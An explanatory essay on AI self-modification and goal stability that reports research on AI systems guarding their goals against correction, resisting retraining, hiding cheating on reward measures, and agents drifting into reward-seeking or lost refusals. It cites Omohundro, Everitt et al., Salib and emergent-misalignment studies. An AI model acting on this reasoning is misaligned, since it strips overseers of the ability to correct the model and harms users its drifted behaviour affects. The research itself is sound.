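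The difference appears when a new company announces that it fines 30% of late payers. With c = 10, the product is 3 and the assistant pays early, but with c = 2.5, the product is 0.75 and it waits, because training meant to correct an estimate has instead reduced the weight it gives to fines. A real network doesn't store p and c as separate numbers, so it is even harder to tell which of them has changed.

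Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes a similar case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. It needed a key for each chest and received a reward only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. After training, the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had learned to value keys as well as chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

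Some repairs to a system's reasoning require changing its preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could keep paying to move and never be better off. To be consistent, they have to reverse at least one of these preferences, but logic doesn't determine which one, and their favourite city depends on that choice.

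### Wireheading

A mind that can edit itself can also add errors it finds comfortable. Sotala uses the term wireheading for when a mind modifies itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. His example is an upload that is distressed because its friends are dying and gives itself the delusion that they will always be alive. Afterwards it may not want to repair itself because, as far as it can tell, nothing is wrong.

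Whether the delusion is attractive depends on what the upload wants. The delusion works if the upload wants to stop feeling distress, but if it wants its friends to live, it can see before making the change that the delusion won't help them. Omohundro draws the same distinction for a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If the robot's goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing, but a false number doesn't help if its goal is to win games.

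Designers may intend a system to pursue actual success but get one that pursues the recorded measure of it, because training has to reward some recorded measure. Salib points out that developers will discard systems that openly cheat on that measure early in training. That makes wireheading less likely, but a system that hides its cheating could still be kept.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is the tendency to protect their goals. An agent chooses its actions, including any change to its goals, by how well they serve its present goals. If an agent that loves books acquired the goal of burning them, its future self would burn books. This result is terrible by the agent's present goals,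 so it will avoid the change.

Omohundro expects self-modifying systems to be careful. A more efficient algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, but a subtle change of goals does damage for just as long. He expects a system to study itself closely and state its goals explicitly before it changes anything. He doesn't expect caution to stop it from modifying itself, and he thinks people couldn't stop it either. For example, if they gave it an aversion to editing its own code, it might build another program to do the forbidden computations.

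He allows three exceptions. First, an agent's goal might refer to the goal itself, as in "let the goal stored inside me have the value zero". Second, storing the goal might take so much memory that the agent deletes parts it expects never to use. Third, in an exception he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent that openly gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, may deter others from attacking. The change makes sense under the agent's old goals, but if someone attacks anyway, the new desire may lead it to act against those goals.

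### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for some agents. In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world, and the program or goal that it will use at the next step. It tries to maximise

E[u(1) + γu(2) + γ²u(3) + …],

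where u(n) is a score between 0 and 1 for how things stand at step n, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Agents can differ in which goal supplies the scores, the present one or the one they will have by then. They can also differ in whether they expect their present program or the changed one to choose their later actions.

Suppose the assistant scores 1 on days when it pays every bill and 0 on other days, and that it succeeds on 90% of days. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a score of 1 every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and the assistant's current performance is worth 9. Now suppose it discovers a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every day a score of 1, whatever happens. After running the command, it would have no reason to pay bills and would stop paying them.

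| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions from | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Either program | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present program | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The changed program | 9 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change even if it foresees that the bills will go unpaid, because it judges the result by its new goal, which does not include paying them. It may then care only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring the old goal. The ignorant agent judges by its present goal but assumes that it will go on paying bills as before, so it is indifferent to the change and may make it by accident or for some trivial reason. Only the realistic agent has grounds to refuse, because it both judges by its present goal and foresees that the bills will go unpaid.

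Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best program for its goal, every program it changes itself into will also act optimally by that original goal, in every situation that actually arises. The agent can still accept harmless changes, such as one that lets it reach the same decisions faster, so its designers don't need to punish self-modification itself.

The theorem does not rule out every kind of cheating. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" to mean tampering with the evidence or reward an agent receives from outside, and they treat it separately from self-modification. A realistic chess agent would not replace its goal, but it might still alter the chess program to report wins.

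### What the theorem assumes

The proof concerns an ideal agent that always finds the best action. Its goal is an explicit function, and it can change either its goal or its beliefs without affecting the other. It also knows how each possible modification will affect its later behaviour, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax.

Language models meet none of these conditions. Nobody can identify which weights contain a model's goals. When Fan and colleagues' model edited itself, its tests measured only accuracy in mathematics. With respect to its goals, it was close to what Everitt calls an ignorant agent, because it could not predict whether an edit that helped it finish its answers would also make it, say, less honest. The theorem shows what a system would need to protect its goals, but it is no reason to expect present systems to do so.

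### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws. According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Researchers call it emergent misalignment; a misaligned system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

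Two control runs help to explain this effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material, which gave the assistant an innocent reason to write the flaws. This suggests that the affected models learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user unsafe code, and applied it elsewhere.

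*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists many replications. Training on bad medical advice or on examples of cheating at tests has the same effect, which also occurs in reasoning models. Researchers have found directions in the hidden states that correspond to a persona, and altering these directions changes the misbehaviour. Even training on harmless material, in this case outdated bird classifications, shifted the identity that models adopted.

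Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that models learn a broad change more easily than a narrow one. A plausible explanation is that "give harmful answers" needs one adjustment, while "give harmful answers only about code" also needs the model to recognise when the rule applies. If the training examples are all about code, they fit both rules equally well.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one fine-tuning run to see whether a model could learn a narrow skill without the broad damage. They found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. However, the damage varied between questions, and a model's hidden states before fine-tuning helped predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards. If such predictions also work for new training data, a system could use them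 to decide what to test before it accepts a change.

A system that corrects one particular fault in itself is likely to train on narrow data. SEAL's models, for example, trained on notes about a single passage at a time. Julian Minder and colleagues argued in 2026 that narrow data, such as insecure code alone, is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and recommended mixing in ordinary examples. Their criticism matters less for self-modification, where narrow data is realistic.

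Repairs aimed at reasoning have their own risks. To correct a framing effect, a system might train itself to give the same answer however a question is worded. But such training can also entrench a bad tendency, as the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) indicates. Bad tendencies can also be easy to create. For that study, researchers made models with 7 to 20 billion weights sycophantic by training each one on only about 20 examples, repeated ten times.

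### Agents that drift

Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples on purpose. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents lose their good behaviour when they are only trying to get better at their work. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task).

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues used models that invent programming problems and then train on their own solutions. All of these models gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after the training. When the researchers repeated the training with two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

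Changes to the scaffold had large effects too. One agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of programming tasks three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. When given those notes, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. In another experiment, a search program tried to improve an agent's workflow for writing code. The best version made three attempts at each task and then picked one. The selection step tended to choose detailed answers, and when the request was for malware, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

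| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | After a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The first agent was warned to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, and the second agent's answer-selection step was warned to pay attention to safety. Both warnings helped, but neither restored the original behaviour. For the changed weights, Shao and colleagues added a short round of safety training, which raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

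Drift can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded from its records that refunds lead to high ratings, and by round 60 its behaviour had collapsed. This is close to goal misgeneralisation, except that the agent learned the wrong goal from its records while its weights stayed the same. In a larger set of 40 cases, leading models given such records often chose whatever had earned good ratings before, at the expense of the customer or the business, but never did so without the records. The researchers had written those records themselves, so the 40 cases show that misleading experience can misdirect an agent, but not how often agents acquire such experience.

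Most of these results show a loss of caution, which is not quite the same as a new goal. A network may lose the habit of refusing to write malware when it trains on something else, as it can lose any other skill. The feedback the agents received also did nothing to preserve the habit, because it measured only success at the task. Deleting the notes should restore the agent's refusals, but someone has to notice the loss first, and an agent that checks only its programming scores will not detect it.

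### Reasons to hold back

An AI that knew self-modification could change its goals might decide not to improve itself. Salib argues that it would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable AI. By "fear" he means only that the AI acts as if it were afraid. If the new version has different goals, it will compete with the old one for resources and probably win.

He considers several ways an AI might keep its goals intact. It could build a successor and give it a copy of its own reward function, the formula its makers used to train it. But if that function rewards an AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become rivals. Both versions could instead share a single reward function, or the AI could retrain itself with its original one. But what an AI learns to value may differ from what its training rewarded. An AI that made paper clips by bending metal may have come to value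 bending, while its improved version discovers casting and values that instead. Its makers would be pleased with the extra paper clips, but the original AI would regard the new version as a failure. To pass on its real goals, the original AI would first have to find them among its billions of weights.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60% of what it currently wants if it stays as it is. If it modifies itself, it expects to achieve 100% if its goals survive the change and nothing if they don't. It should make the change only if it is more than 60% confident that its goals will survive. If the improved version would achieve only 66%, the required confidence rises to 60/66, or about 91%.

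An AI's behaviour therefore depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, recognising the danger, or making a successor that shares its goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and making such a successor the hardest. If so, an AI would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would then wait until it could make a successor that shares its goals. He predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way," progress will stall for a time at roughly human level.

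One objection is that many improvements hardly threaten an AI's goals. It could move to faster processors, add a calculator, or make temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would compete with each other, and that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities. He accepts that better hardware carries relatively little risk, but points out that getting it may take large projects that people could notice. This reply is weaker for small additions such as a calculator, and an AI that had made many of them might become capable enough to solve the harder problem of making riskier improvements without changing its goals.

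Backups also reduce the danger, but only if the unmodified version of the AI controls them, because a version with new goals would have reason not to restore the old ones. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the unedited model made the final decision about each edit. This is safer, provided that the unedited model tests for changes in goals as well as in skills.

Competition weakens the argument further. People are building more capable AI despite similar fears, partly because they expect others to do so if they stop. If an AI expects a rival to overtake it, or its makers to replace it, it may achieve only 30% of what it wants by staying as it is. In the example, the confidence it needs then falls from 60% to 30%. Salib thinks that AIs could agree to hold back more easily than people can, and cites game theory work on how programs can co-operate. But an agreement among AIs would not bind the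 companies that train them. At present people decide when a model is retrained, and a reluctant model would have to resist them to make any difference.

There is also a selection effect if only some AIs guard their goals, because those that don't will change themselves first. Current language models can explain the danger, since their training text discusses it, but when Fan and colleagues told models to edit their own weights, the models mostly tried to do so.

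### Keeping a bad goal or losing a good one

A system may lose a good goal by accident if it can't predict the effects of its changes. Being able to predict them well helps it protect its goals, but it may then keep a bad one indefinitely. The same system could go through both stages, with its goals drifting until it understands itself well enough to protect whichever ones it has by then.

Some people hope that a more intelligent AI would recognise that its goals were bad and correct them. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects one version of this hope, in which people trick an AI with alien goals into believing that it wants a good future, so that it rebuilds itself to match. Turning alien goals into humane ones may be about as hard as building a well-aligned AI from scratch, and an AI able to do that reliably could probably tell that it was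 being deceived. Omohundro's argument also counts against the hope, because an AI that judges its present goals by those same goals finds no fault to correct.

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong goal. If they built it to learn its goals gradually from people, it may modify itself to stop learning, because further learning could change its current goals. For example, a household assistant of this kind that first learned to save money might refuse to learn that its user had begun to care more about privacy.

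Safeguards against accidentally losing a good goal can conflict with safeguards against keeping a bad one. Comparing every new version of the system with the original, and rejecting any whose goals have changed, protects a good goal, but if the original goal was bad, the same comparison would reject the correction.
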